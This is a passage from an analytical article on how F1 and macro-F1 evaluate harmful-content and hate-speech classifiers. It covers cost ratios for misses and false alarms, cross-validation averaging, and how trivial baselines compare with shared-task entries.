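The GermEval series, which also includes the 2026 contest on extremist tweets, used the F1 of averages in 2021. Teams had to detect toxic comments on the Facebook page of a German political talk show. *Overview of the GermEval 2021 Shared Task* (Risch, Stoll and colleagues, 2021) prints the formula and gives the usual reason for using it, unequal class sizes.

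The test set had 944 comments, 350 of them toxic. A run from the team DeTox scored 58.95 and finished directly above one from the team IRCologne, which scored 57.63. The published averages of precision and recall, together with the class sizes, are enough to work out how many comments each run flagged and how many of those were toxic. The DeTox run flagged 101 comments and caught 61 of the toxic ones (17%). The IRCologne run flagged 259 and caught 127 (36%). If the runs are ranked by the mean of the two class F1 scores, DeTox gets 52.1 and IRCologne gets 57.0, so the order reverses.

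*Overview of the GermEval 2018 Shared Task* (Wiegand, Siegel and Ruppenhofer, 2018) gives no formula for its official averages, but they match the F1 of averaged precision and averaged recall. The main task was to separate offensive tweets, 34% of the test set, from the rest. Ranking by the mean of the class F1 scores would keep the same winner but move a run from the team uhhLT from fourth place to second. That run caught 69% of the offensive tweets, while the two runs it would overtake caught 57%. Another run, which caught only 41%, would score three points lower.

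A further task in 2018 had four labels, and one of them, profanity, applied to only 48 of the 3,532 test tweets. The fourth-place run used this label three times and was right once, a precision of 33% on the class. Without that one correct prediction, its official score would have been 39.5 instead of 43.0, below all ten runs that Wiegand and colleagues list. The same prediction adds one point to the mean of class F1 scores.

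Participants do not always know which formula the organisers will apply. Opitz cites a team in a 2023 SemEval contest that trained and validated its system without knowing that the organisers averaged precision and recall across classes before computing F1.

### Averaging over categories of harm

The mean of F1 scores avoids the problem of the single lucky flag, but it has its own bias when categories differ greatly in size. Each category counts equally, yet improving a rare one can raise the average much more than improving a common one.

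Lipton and colleagues show this with two labels, one that applies to half of the items and one that applies to a tenth. As the previous section derived, a program without any information can expect an F1 of at most 2b / (1 + b) on a label with base rate b. That is 0.667 for the common label and 0.182 for the rare one, for a mean of 0.424. Becoming perfect on only the common label would raise the mean to 0.591, while becoming perfect on only the rare label would raise it to 0.833 (Lipton and colleagues print 0.84 because they round intermediate values).

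In general, the distance between the trivial score and a perfect one is

1 − 2b / (1 + b) = (1 − b) / (1 + b),

which is 0.33 for a label on half of the items, 0.82 for one on a tenth and 0.98 for one on a hundredth. Lipton and colleagues conclude that the average can be said to give more weight to rare labels instead of equal weight to all. A team that wants to raise its category-averaged F1 has most to gain from rare categories, whether or not they are the most harmful.

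However, if the model cannot recognise a rare category, the same measure favours flagging far too much, as with "Platypus" in the previous section's medical-tagging system. This is because of how F1 changes when the model flags one more item.

If a category contains *a* items and the classifier flags *c* items, F1 is 2TP / (*a* + *c*), where TP is the number of correct flags. Flagging one more item that has probability *s* of belonging to the category adds 2*s* to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 if *s* is more than half the current F1. The best threshold is therefore half of the best F1 the model can reach, a result that Lipton and colleagues prove for models whose scores are accurate probabilities. This threshold is near 0.5 for a category the model detects almost perfectly and near zero for one it can barely detect.

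| Term assigned to articles | Times assigned | Best F1 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2,346 | 0.916 | 0.458 |
| Male | 1,472 | 0.806 | 0.403 |
| Phosphinic Acids | 1,401 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Adult | 1,063 | 0.700 | 0.350 |
| Platypus | 980 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |

The system assigned "Phosphinic Acids", a class of chemical compounds, almost as often as "Male". Lipton and colleagues had compressed the table of word counts before training, which can erase very rare words. If this erased the only clue to a term, the model had no information for predicting that term.

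When they chose thresholds to maximise micro F1 instead, they saw no such oddities. Micro F1 uses the same threshold for every term, equal to half of the pooled F1, and the predicted probabilities for a term the classifier cannot detect never reach it.

Lipton and colleagues did not study moderation, so applying their result to harm categories is an inference. Suppose a tool has seven categories of harm, and the model cannot recognise one that applies to 10 of the 10,000 posts. Flagging every post for that category raises its F1 from 0 to 0.002 and the average over the seven categories by 0.0003, but it also produces 9,990 false alarms. If the application blocks any post with at least one flag, it now blocks all of them, despite the slightly higher average F1.

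This could only happen if the developer tunes a separate threshold for each category and does not check the number of flags. It would also take a very large tuning set. By the bound from the previous section, a category with a prevalence of 0.1% needs about a million items before flagging everything reliably scores best. On smaller sets, the chosen threshold may flag almost nothing. The incentive to overflag would be stronger where category scores cover unsafe items only, as in the study by Mo and colleagues, because the category is then a larger share of the scored items and flags on safe items do not lower the score. A table with the number of flags per category would show either problem.

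### Categories with no positives or no flags

Rare categories can also cause division by zero. If a classifier flags nothing in a category that has positives, as always-safe did, precision is 0/0 but the count formula for F1 gives 0. If the test set has no items of the category and the classifier flags some, recall is 0/0 and the count formula again gives 0. The formula itself becomes 0/0 only when the test set has no items of the category and the classifier flags none, because true positives, false positives and false negatives are then all zero.

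According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *f1_score* returns 0 in this last case and raises a warning. Users can change the value with the zero_division setting, which accepts 0, 1 or "not a number". Choosing "not a number" leaves the category out of the average. An older version of the documentation describes the warning more broadly, as applying whenever precision or recall is undefined.

When a category has no examples and the classifier flags none, the argument for setting F1 to 1 is that the classifier made no mistake. A score of 0 would put it level with a program that flags every item when nothing in the test set is harmful. The argument for 0 is that a category with no examples usually means a poor test set, and that a score of 1 would hide a model that never flags anything.

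The score assigned to a category whose F1 is undefined can change the macro average substantially. If a model has an F1 of 0.6 on each of six categories, and a seventh category has no examples in the test set and gets no flags, the macro F1 is about 0.51 when the seventh category is scored as 0 and about 0.66 when it is scored as 1.

| Value for the empty category | The model | Always-safe |
|---|---|---|
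| 0 | 0.514 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.657 | 0.143 |
| Left out | 0.600 | 0 |

If an undefined F1 is counted as 1, always-safe gets a macro F1 of 0.143 without finding anything. A single false alarm in the empty category lowers the model's macro F1 by 0.143, because that category's F1 drops from 1 to 0.

When each item has exactly one label, scikit-learn by default averages F1 over the labels that occur among the true labels or the predictions. A category absent from both is left out of the average. If the classifier predicts that category even once, it is included with an F1 of 0, and the model's average drops from 0.600 to about 0.514.

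### Averaging over parts of a data set

Small data sets produce these undefined cases more often because researchers commonly test on them by cross-validation. They split the data into equal parts, called folds, and test on each fold in turn after training on the others. This gives several F1 scores for one class, which can be combined in more than one way. Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, informally reviewed dozens of articles and found that most did not say which way they had used.

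One method averages the F1 scores of the folds. Another averages precision and recall over the folds and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is the F1 of averages with folds in place of classes. A third adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all folds and computes F1 once. Forman and Scholz compared the three methods on two text-classification tasks with four folds, about 1,500 items and 1% positives.

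| Task | Counts added up | Mean of fold F1 scores | F1 of averaged precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 positives, flags in every fold | 58% | 69% | 73% |
| 16 positives, one fold without flags counted as 0 | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| The same task, that fold left out | not applicable | 89% | 91% |

In the task with 15 positives, one fold had 13 false alarms and a precision of 24%. When Forman and Scholz averaged the fold scores, the other folds diluted this result, but when they summed the counts, all 13 false alarms remained in the total. In the task with 16 positives, the classifier made no false alarms but flagged nothing in one fold. Its score ranged from 67% to 91%, depending only on how it was calculated.

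A simulation compared ways of computing F1 in ten-fold cross-validation, using a million runs with 1,000 items each and a classifier whose true precision and recall were both 80%. Adding up the counts from all folds before computing F1 gave almost exactly the true value. With 1% positives, scoring folds where the classifier flagged nothing as 0 made the estimate too low, and leaving those folds out made it too high. With 5% positives, such folds were rare, but computing F1 from precision and recall averaged across folds still gave a result more than 1% too high.

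The mean of fold scores was too low even though 0 is the correct F1 for a fold that has positives but no flags. F1 rises steeply with the first few true positives and then flattens, so an unlucky fold lowers the mean more than a lucky fold raises it. Accuracy does not have this problem when folds are equal in size, because its average over folds equals the accuracy over all items.

Forman and Scholz found that one interface of WEKA, a machine-learning toolkit, added up the counts across folds, while another averaged the fold scores. They recommend adding up the counts. Averaging fold scores, which they describe as common practice, penalises a cautious classifier that sometimes flags nothing in a fold. They warn that some published comparisons therefore favour methods with more false alarms.

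## What does F1 assume about the cost of a miss and of a false alarm?

F1 has no setting for how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Choosing a detector or threshold by F1 still trades one against the other at some rate, which you can work out with a little algebra. That rate depends mostly on how well the detector works, so it can differ between two detectors tested on the same posts.

### A cost per post

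The comparison needs a measure that states its price openly. Let the cost ratio λ be the number of false alarms that one missed harmful post is worth. The average cost per post, counted in false alarms, is then

risk = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) uses this formula to compare moderation models. The formula is the two-class case of expected cost, which *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) defines with a separate cost for every combination of true class and decision. That paper advises setting the costs with experts in the task, and notes that the class shares in the formula can be those expected in real use, even if the test set has a different mix.

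The formula leads to a simple rule for when to flag. Suppose the detector's scores are calibrated, meaning that 30% of the posts it scores at 0.3 really are harmful. A post with probability s of being harmful costs 1 − s on average if the detector flags it, and λs if the detector lets it through. Flagging is cheaper when λs is larger than 1 − s, which means

s > 1 / (1 + λ).

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.1, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01. The threshold doesn't depend on how good the detector is or how rare harmful posts are.

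### The price that harmful-class F1 implies

Under harmful-class F1, the best threshold for calibrated scores is half the best F1 that the detector can reach, as Lipton and colleagues proved. Setting F/2 equal to 1/(1 + λ) gives the cost ratio for which the same threshold would be right:

λ = (2 − F) / F.

| Best F1 the detector can reach | Threshold | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 9 |
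| 0.4 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.2 |

A team that improves its hate speech detector's F1 from 0.2 to 0.9 presumably still considers a miss as bad, relative to a false alarm, as it did before. But if it tunes the threshold for F1 both times, it accepts nine false alarms to avoid one miss at the lower score and only slightly more than one at the higher score. This ratio, λ, cannot fall below 1 because F1 cannot exceed 1, so F1 does not suit a product whose owners consider false alarms worse than misses.

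The relative weight F1 gives to misses and false alarms also depends on the other posts in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1. If that is the highest probability in the batch, the F1-maximising rule flags the item. In a large batch where every other item has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the rule does not flag it. Under a fixed cost ratio, the decision would be the same in both batches.

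These results assume accurate probabilities and a free choice of threshold. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (2025) shows that they can fail when the classifier must separate the classes with a straight line. The best line for an F-score can have a very different slope from the one that standard training finds, and moving the threshold shifts the line without changing its slope.

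### The price that two-class macro F1 implies

The same reasoning applies to two-class macro F1, with one more term. Let F_h and F_s be the F1 scores of the harmful and safe classes. As before, their denominators are π + q and 2 − π − q, where q is the share of posts flagged. Suppose the detector flags a further small share ε of posts, each with probability s of being harmful.

The numerator of F_h grows by 2sε and its denominator by ε, so F_h changes by about ε(2s − F_h) / (π + q). The numerator of F_s shrinks by 2(1 − s)ε and its denominator by ε, so F_s changes by about ε(F_s − 2(1 − s)) / (2 − π − q). Macro F1 rises if the sum of the two changes is positive. Solving for s gives a threshold that is a weighted mean of

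F_h / 2 and 1 − F_s / 2,

with weights 1/(π + q) and 1/(2 − π − q). The two denominators add up to 2, which simplifies the result to

threshold = ½ [(2 − π − q) × F_h / 2 + (π + q) × (1 − F_s / 2)].

*Online Classification with Complex Metrics* (2016) proves that the best classifier is a cut-off on the probability for a broad family of measures that rise with true positives and true negatives. Macro F1 rises with both at a fixed prevalence, so the result justifies looking for a threshold. The proof excludes cases where many items share exactly the cut-off probability.

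When harmful posts are rare and the detector flags few posts, nearly all the weight in the macro F1 threshold falls on F_h / 2. In the running example, the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate has class scores of 0.623 and 0.994. If it cannot reach a higher macro F1, the threshold is 0.314 and the implied λ is 2.2, the same to one decimal place as under harmful-class F1.

The two measures differ on other mixtures. If the classes are equally common and the detector makes equally many errors of each kind, the macro F1 threshold is 0.5 and λ is 1, however good the detector is. If 80% of the items are harmful and F1 is 0.9 on the harmful class and 0.6 on the benign class, the threshold is 0.65 and λ is about 0.54. So when most of the test prompts are harmful, a miss can count less than a false alarm under macro F1, which never happens under harmful-class F1.

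The weight macro F1 gives a miss relative to a false alarm also depends on the number of flags. At a prevalence of 1%, the formula gives a threshold of 0.25% for a program that flags nothing, so its first flag raises macro F1 even if that flag has only one chance in 400 of being right. For the detector that flags 2,070 posts, the threshold is 9.7%, which corresponds to a λ of about 9. Only 4.3% of the posts it flags are harmful, so it could raise its macro F1 by no longer flagging the least suspicious of them.

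### Hand and Christen's criticism

Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, reached a similar complaint by another route in 2018. They work on record linkage, the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same person or thing. They rewrote F1 as an ordinary weighted average,

F1 = p × recall + (1 − p) × precision,

where p is the number of true matches divided by the sum of true matches and predicted matches. In moderation terms, that is harmful / (harmful + flagged). The weight therefore depends on how many posts the detector flags. In the running example, recall has a weight of 0.05 for the detector that flags 2,070 posts, 0.35 for the one that flags 189, and 0.99 for the program that flags a single post. Hand and Christen argue that the importance of recall should come from the problem and the user, and never from the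 system under test. They compare the practice to measuring one person in centimetres and another in inches and calling the one with the larger number taller.

They propose setting each system's threshold so that all systems flag the same number of items, which gives them all the same p. One convention would be to flag as many items as there are true matches, so that p is 0.5 and precision equals recall. They tried this on 1,295 bibliographic records with four ways of weighting the author, title, venue and year. One weighting was best for p below about 0.55, a second over a short interval above that, and a third beyond that interval, while the fourth was never best.

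For moderation, the remedy would have each detector flag its 100 most suspicious posts out of the 10,000. Macro F1 would then penalize no detector for flagging too many or too few posts, and the comparison would exclude both constant classifiers. The remedy works only for systems that output a score, and a live platform does not know how many of its posts are harmful.

In *A Review of the F-Measure*, Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023) note that F1 comes from document search, where there can be any number of irrelevant documents and it does not matter how many the system correctly ignores. They accept F1 only where errors on one of the classes do not matter. Moderation hardly meets that condition, because errors on the safe class affect people's legitimate posts.

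They also suggest that users who know how much recall matters to them replace F1 with w × recall + (1 − w) × precision, where w is a fixed weight. This average guards poorly against trivial classifiers. With equal weights, always-harmful scores (1 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.505 in the running example, while the detector with 20% false alarms scores only (0.9 + 0.043) / 2 = 0.472. The harmonic mean at least stays low when precision is 1%.

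Powers (2015) had been harsher in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, calling the measure unsuitable in most contexts. According to Christen and colleagues, Powers also objected to averaging F scores because they are not proportions of anything. If that objection is right, it counts against every kind of macro F1.

One defence of F1 is that p need not mean "importance". The terms p × recall and (1 − p) × precision are always equal, because each comes to TP / (harmful + flagged). The weights are just whatever makes the two terms match, and any harmonic mean can be rewritten as a weighted average in this way. This is a fair point, but the threshold calculation doesn't rely on the rewriting, and it still shows that the relative cost F1 assigns to a miss and a false alarm changes from one detector to the next.

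The other answer is to give F1 a plain meaning, as Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020) do with a transformed score, F-star, equal to F / (2 − F). Of all posts that are harmful, flagged or both, F-star is the share that are correctly flagged. It ranks systems exactly as F1 does, and its reciprocal is the implied λ.

Sumpter (2026), in *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure*, interprets the F1 threshold using two posts drawn at random, one from the harmful posts and, separately, one from the flagged posts. The threshold with the best F1 comes close to maximising the chance that the first post is flagged and the second is harmful. On two benchmark data sets, with two classifiers each, the threshold that maximised this chance gave an F1 within 0.005 of the best possible. Sumpter suggests this is partly why F1 works well in practice.

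Sumpter nevertheless agrees that F1 does not measure anything a user would naturally want to know, and proposes measuring precision at a different threshold, found by lowering the cut-off until a random flagged item and a random true positive are equally likely to have the higher score. At that threshold, one classifier found 72% of the positives in a set of mammogram regions, 2.3% of which were positive, and 49% of its flags were right. The proposal is for developers who do not yet know which trade-off their users want. Like F1, it sets a relative weight for misses and false alarms, in this case through the ranking of the scores, though a user can shift that weight in either direction.

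### What F-beta fixes

The usual reply to complaints about equal weighting is F-beta, which van Rijsbergen introduced in a 1979 book on information retrieval for users who attach β times as much importance to recall as to precision:

F_β = (1 + β²)TP / [(1 + β²)TP + FP + β²FN].

Chzhen (2019), in *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification*, proves that the best threshold is the best reachable F_β divided by 1 + β². The implied cost ratio is therefore

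λ = (1 + β²) / F_β − 1.

| Best reachable score | λ under F0.5 | λ under F1 | λ under F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.3 | 9 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

F-beta lets the user adjust how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm. The smallest possible λ, the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss, is β². A team that tunes for F2 therefore never treats a miss as equal to fewer than four false alarms, while F0.5 can count a miss as less serious than a false alarm. But λ also depends on the quality of the detector, which can matter more than β. For a weak detector with a best score of 0.2, tuning for F0.5, which is meant to favor precision, makes a miss count as much as 5.3 false alarms, compared with 4.6 for a strong detector tuned for F2 with a best score of 0.9. F-beta also ignores true negatives, as F1 does, and a large β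 makes flagging everything look better. On a balanced test set, a classifier that labels everything harmful has an F1 of 0.667 and an F2 of 0.833.

In *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, Holzmann and Klar (2024) simulated this effect as positives become rare. They drew 100,000 items from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions, estimated probabilities with logistic regression, and found the cut-off that maximised each score.

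| Measure | Share of positives | Best cut-off | Implied λ | Positives found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1.5 | 30% | 0.250 | 3.0 | 87% |
| F1.5 | 1% | 0.099 | 9.1 | 43% |
| F0.5 | 30% | 0.644 | 0.6 | 61% |
| F0.5 | 1% | 0.318 | 2.1 | 18% |

Holzmann and Klar conclude that these measures favour classifiers that ignore the rare class. Their modified F-score has a tuning parameter to prevent this. At 1% positives, it led to a cut-off of 0.018, which corresponds to a λ of about 55, and a recall of 76%.

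The fall in recall looks less serious when errors are weighted by their costs. If a miss still counted three times as much as a false alarm (λ = 3) when positives fell to 1%, the cut-off would stay at 0.25 and recall would drop below the 43% that F1.5 achieves. When harmful posts are rarer, a flag needs stronger evidence to justify its false alarms. F-beta limits the drop in recall by implicitly raising the relative weight of a miss, from 3 to 9 in the simulation, and the modified score raises it further. A platform may want that, but it should choose it deliberately.

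*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends using expected cost instead of F-beta for all classification decisions. It also calls macro F1 bad practice because the metric averages scores from several separate detection problems, even though the system makes only one decision per item.

### Always-safe on cost

Always-safe raises no false alarms and misses every harmful post, so in the running example it costs 0.01λ per post. The detector with 90% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate costs 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × λ × 0.1, or 0.198 + 0.001λ. The two costs are equal at λ = 22, and always-safe costs less below that. The next table gives the total costs for 10,000 posts, in units of one false alarm, and includes the better-tuned versions of the detector for comparison.

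| Classifier | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 22 | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-safe | 100 | 1,000 | 2,200 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Detector, 20% false alarms | 1,990 | 2,080 | 2,200 | 2,980 | 11,980 |
| Detector, 10% false alarms | 1,000 | 1,090 | 1,210 | 1,990 | 10,990 |
| Detector, 1% false alarms | 109 | 199 | 319 | 1,099 | 10,099 |
| Always-harmful | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

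The detector has a lower cost than always-safe when λ, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, is above the number of false alarms per harmful post caught, here 1,980 / 90 = 22. Equivalently, its precision must be above 1/(1 + λ), which is also the threshold for flagging a single post. Above λ = 792, the number of correctly passed posts per miss, flagging everything has a lower cost than using the detector. Random flagging never has a lower cost than the better of the two constant classifiers, because its cost is a weighted average of theirs.

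A trivial classifier can therefore look competitive because it is competitive. If one missed post is as bad as ten false alarms, the platform is better off without the first detector, and macro F1 correctly ranks it (0.486) below the always-safe classifier (0.497).

The point at which macro F1 starts to favor the always-safe classifier over a detector is right for only one value of λ, the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. With 90% recall and 1% of posts harmful, always-safe overtakes the detector once the detector raises 1,753 false alarms for its 90 catches, or 19.5 per catch, which corresponds to λ = 19.5. The figure is 26 at 50% recall, and 5 at 90% recall if 10% of posts are harmful. A platform that counts a miss as 50 false alarms would still prefer the 90%-recall detector when it raises slightly more than 1,753 false alarms, even though macro F1 ranks it below always-safe. A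 platform that counts a miss as 5 false alarms would prefer always-safe to the detector with a 10% false-alarm rate, even though that detector scores 0.550 on macro F1 and always-safe scores 0.497.

A detector with calibrated scores never has to cost more than always-safe. If a miss costs λ times as much as a false alarm and the threshold is 1/(1 + λ), the detector flags a post only when flagging has the lower expected cost, and at worst it flags nothing. If a detector does cost more than always-safe, either its threshold is wrong for λ or its scores are not accurate probabilities. At the benchmark error rates Hu reports, with 5% harmful items and λ = 1, the lowest-cost model of the five in the ranking misses 54% of harmful items, and always-safe costs less than half as much.

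### How much is a missed post worth?

Opinions on the right value of λ start from different harms. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) takes the safety engineer's view, in which letting a harmful message through is a "critical failure" and blocking a harmless one is merely a "utility loss". It tracks misses through the false omission rate, the share of passed items that are harmful. That rate can mislead when harm is rare, since always-safe misses every harmful item but has a false omission rate of only 1% in the running example.

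Other researchers treat both errors as harms. Hu argues that wrongly flagging posts silences users and overloads human reviewers, and that missing harmful posts defeats the purpose of moderation. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026), which uses data from a working moderation system, warns that false alarms can penalise ambiguous or context-dependent speech and recommends balancing the two errors separately for each application.

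The harm done by a false alarm depends largely on what happens after a post is flagged. If the platform deletes the post, a false alarm removes someone's legitimate speech. If a person reads the post first, a false alarm takes a little of that person's time. A detector that raises 22 false alarms for every harmful post it catches might therefore be unacceptable as an automatic filter but useful as a sorting aid for human reviewers, such as the newspaper moderators who preferred extra false alarms to misses.

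In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how bad a miss and a false alarm are. They recruited 160 people, 24 of them for a pilot, and showed them a fictional social network's decisions on 40 tweets, half of them hateful. Participants rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed with each decision. Half the participants used an open-ended scale and half used a 100-point scale.

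| Decision | Open-ended scale | 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweet, correctly detected | 18.15 | 77.00 |
| Harmless tweet, correctly passed | 36.32 | 86.31 |
| Harmless tweet, wrongly flagged | −16.69 | −51.00 |
| Hateful tweet, missed | −28.08 | −62.43 |

By these numbers, a miss is 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm on the first scale and 1.2 times as bad on the second. The table does not support the paper's opposite claim, that users would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent user punished, for which the paper cites the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer.

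The gap narrows further if correct decisions count too. The loss from a miss is then the difference between catching the tweet and missing it, 18.15 + 28.08 = 46.23. The loss from a false alarm is the difference between leaving a harmless tweet alone and flagging it, 36.32 + 16.69 = 53.01. The ratio of the first to the second is 0.87, or 1.02 on the 100-point scale. On either calculation λ is far below 22, so these participants' values would favour always-safe over the first detector. The survey is a weak basis for a policy, since the main study had only 68 people per scale and asked social media users in general, not people whom the tweets attacked.

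### Misses against false alarms in "Beyond Hate"

Some researchers report the direction of a model's errors without weighting one kind of error against the other. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) subtract the false-alarm rate from the miss rate. A positive difference means the model mostly misses harmful content, and a negative one means it mostly flags too much.

Herrmann and colleagues wanted to know whether more detailed labels change this balance. Two experts and one trained non-expert relabelled 2,030 memes from the Hateful Memes data set, which were originally labelled only "hateful" or "not hateful". The new labels separate incivility, a rude or dismissive tone, from intolerance, content that attacks groups or pluralism. About 31% of the memes were both, 13% were only uncivil and 6% were only intolerant. Herrmann and colleagues then trained two open seven-billion-parameter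 models on each set of labels, and tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 without further training.

| Model | Target label | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | Hateful | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Intolerant | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Hateful | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Intolerant | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.1 | Hateful | 0.22 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
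| GPT-5.1 | Intolerant | 0.21 | 0.16 | −0.05 |

LLaVA-1.6 had nearly the same accuracy on both tasks, 0.73 and 0.75, although it missed three quarters of the hateful memes and about half of the intolerant ones. With detailed labels, the sum of the miss and false-alarm rates fell from 0.76 to 0.61 for LLaVA-1.6 and from 0.62 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-VL, so the labels did more than trade one error for the other. However, the two tasks have different targets, so part of the change may come from intolerance being easier to recognise than whatever the original annotators meant by "hateful".

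Equal miss and false-alarm rates don't show that a classifier is good, because a coin flip has a rate of 50% for both. They also don't mean that the two errors do equal damage. If 1% of 10,000 posts are harmful, error rates of 10% on both sides produce 10 misses and 990 false alarms. On the memes, about 35% of which are hateful, the risk formula gives GPT-5.1 a lower risk than both open models once λ, the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm, exceeds about 0.8. If only 1% were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, λ would have to exceed 43.

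A single λ may not suit every type of harm. Herrmann and colleagues call the choice of which harms to moderate a governance decision that platforms may reasonably make differently, and they note that uncivil speech can still contribute to democratic debate. The risk formula can allow for this by giving each type of harm its own prevalence, miss rate and cost ratio. A platform that treats a missed threat as being as bad as 99 false alarms, and a missed insult as being as bad as 2, would flag possible threats at a probability of 1% or higher and possible insults at 33% or higher.

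The choice of labels can determine which mistakes count as errors. Of the 208 memes that the new annotation marked as racist, 92% had the original label "hateful", but only 35% of the 63 marked as politically intolerant did. When a model is trained and scored on the original label, failing to flag one of the other 65% of politically intolerant memes is not counted as an error, while flagging one is counted as a false alarm.

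## Have trivial classifiers come close to real systems in hate-speech competitions?

Yes, most clearly at HatEval 2019, where a program that flagged tweets at random would have outscored at least three quarters of the English entries. Trivial classifiers scored about as high at most other contests, but the real systems there did much better.

### HatEval 2019

HatEval (Basile, Bosco and colleagues, 2019, *SemEval-2019 Task 5*) was a contest on detecting hate speech against immigrants and women in English and Spanish tweets. The organisers collected tweets by watching the accounts of likely victims, downloading the posts of known haters and searching for keywords. Only about 10% of the tweets they labelled were hateful, so they over-represented hateful tweets to make the data set more balanced. In the English test set, 1,260 of the 3,000 tweets (42%) were hateful.

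In the main task, systems had to decide whether a tweet was hateful. The organisers ranked them by macro F1 because they wanted a measure "independent on the class size", but macro F1 does depend on class size. Always-safe scores 0.474 on a mixture with 10% hateful tweets and 0.367 on one with 42%, although it labels every tweet safe in both. Opitz calls independence from class size "prevalence invariance" and shows that the plain average of the two recalls has it.

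The organisers' two baselines were always-safe, which they called "most frequent class", and a support vector machine (a standard learning method) trained on word frequencies with default settings.

| Macro F1 in the main task | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 69 | 39 |
| Always-safe | 0.367 | 0.370 |
| Random flagging at the base rate (computed) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Default support vector machine | 0.451 | 0.701 |
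| Lowest entry | 0.350 | 0.493 |
| Median entry | 0.450 | 0.701 |
| Third quartile | 0.488 | 0.717 |
| Best entry | 0.651 | 0.730 |

In English, 96% of the entries beat always-safe, which leaves three that did not. Only 49% beat the default support vector machine.

A program that flags 42% of the tweets at random is harder to beat than always-safe. It scores 0.500 on average, and a single run on 3,000 tweets is typically within 0.01 of that. About 42% of the English tweets were hateful in both the training and test sets, so the rate can be chosen without seeing the test labels. The fifth-place system in the contest scored 0.519, and the third quartile was 0.488, so the random program would have finished between sixth and nineteenth, ahead of at least 51 of the 69 systems. The winning team, Fermi, scored 0.651 with a support vector machine that used sentence representations from a Google model.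 The runner-up scored 0.571, and the next two scored 0.535.

As in the running example, a detector with some skill can still score below 0.5 if it flags too much. One that catches 90% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flags 81% of the others would score 0.45 on this test set, the same as the median entry. A program that flagged the same number of tweets at random would score 0.40. The organisers' error analysis suggests that English systems overflagged. The three best systems all misclassified the same 569 tweets, and 507 of these errors (89%) were false alarms, which amounts to about 29% of the non-hateful tweets. The analysis covers only these three systems, so we can only infer that the weaker ones failed in the same way.

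Trivial classifiers came close to the English systems because those systems did badly on the English test set. The Spanish task used the same measure and had almost the same share of hateful tweets, 41%, and trivial classifiers scored practically the same there as in English. But the median Spanish entry scored 0.701, and the default support vector machine matched it, so class imbalance and the averaging formula can't be the main explanation.

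In HatEval's second task, a trivial classifier beat every English entry. Systems had to give three yes-or-no labels for each tweet: whether it was hateful, whether it targeted an individual, and whether it was aggressive. The organisers ranked them by exact match, the share of tweets with all three labels right. A non-hateful tweet has "no" for all three, so a program that always answers "no" gets every non-hateful tweet right. These made up 58% of the English test set, giving it a score of 0.580. The best English entry scored 0.570, the second 0.568 and the median 0.312.

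The constant answer was less competitive on macro F1. Basile and colleagues also averaged the macro F1 scores of the three labels, and the constant answer got 0.421, while the third- and fifth-placed systems got 0.632 and 0.614. Exact match gives no credit for recognising a hateful tweet unless the other two labels are also right, but every false alarm loses a full point, so a team could lower its score by trying to find hate speech.

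### OffensEval 2019

OffensEval, another SemEval contest from the same year, asked teams to separate offensive tweets from the rest. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) listed both constant classifiers in the results table of *SemEval-2019 Task 6*. Calling every tweet inoffensive scored a macro F1 of 0.42, and calling every tweet offensive scored 0.22. The formulas for always-safe and always-harmful classifiers give the same values for a test set with 240 offensive tweets out of 860.

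The winner, a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT, scored 0.829, and the median score among the 104 teams was between 0.73 and 0.74. Eight teams scored below 0.5, seven of them between 0.422 and 0.492 and the last at 0.171. Flagging tweets at random would average more than 0.171 on this test set, whatever the rate, so the last team's system must have flagged inoffensive tweets at a higher rate than offensive ones, as it would if the team had swapped the two labels.

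OffensEval looks so different from HatEval because its real systems scored higher, with a median macro F1 of over 0.73 against 0.45. The trivial scores cannot explain the difference, since always-safe also scored higher at OffensEval (0.42 against 0.367) and the ceiling for random flagging is 0.5 in both.

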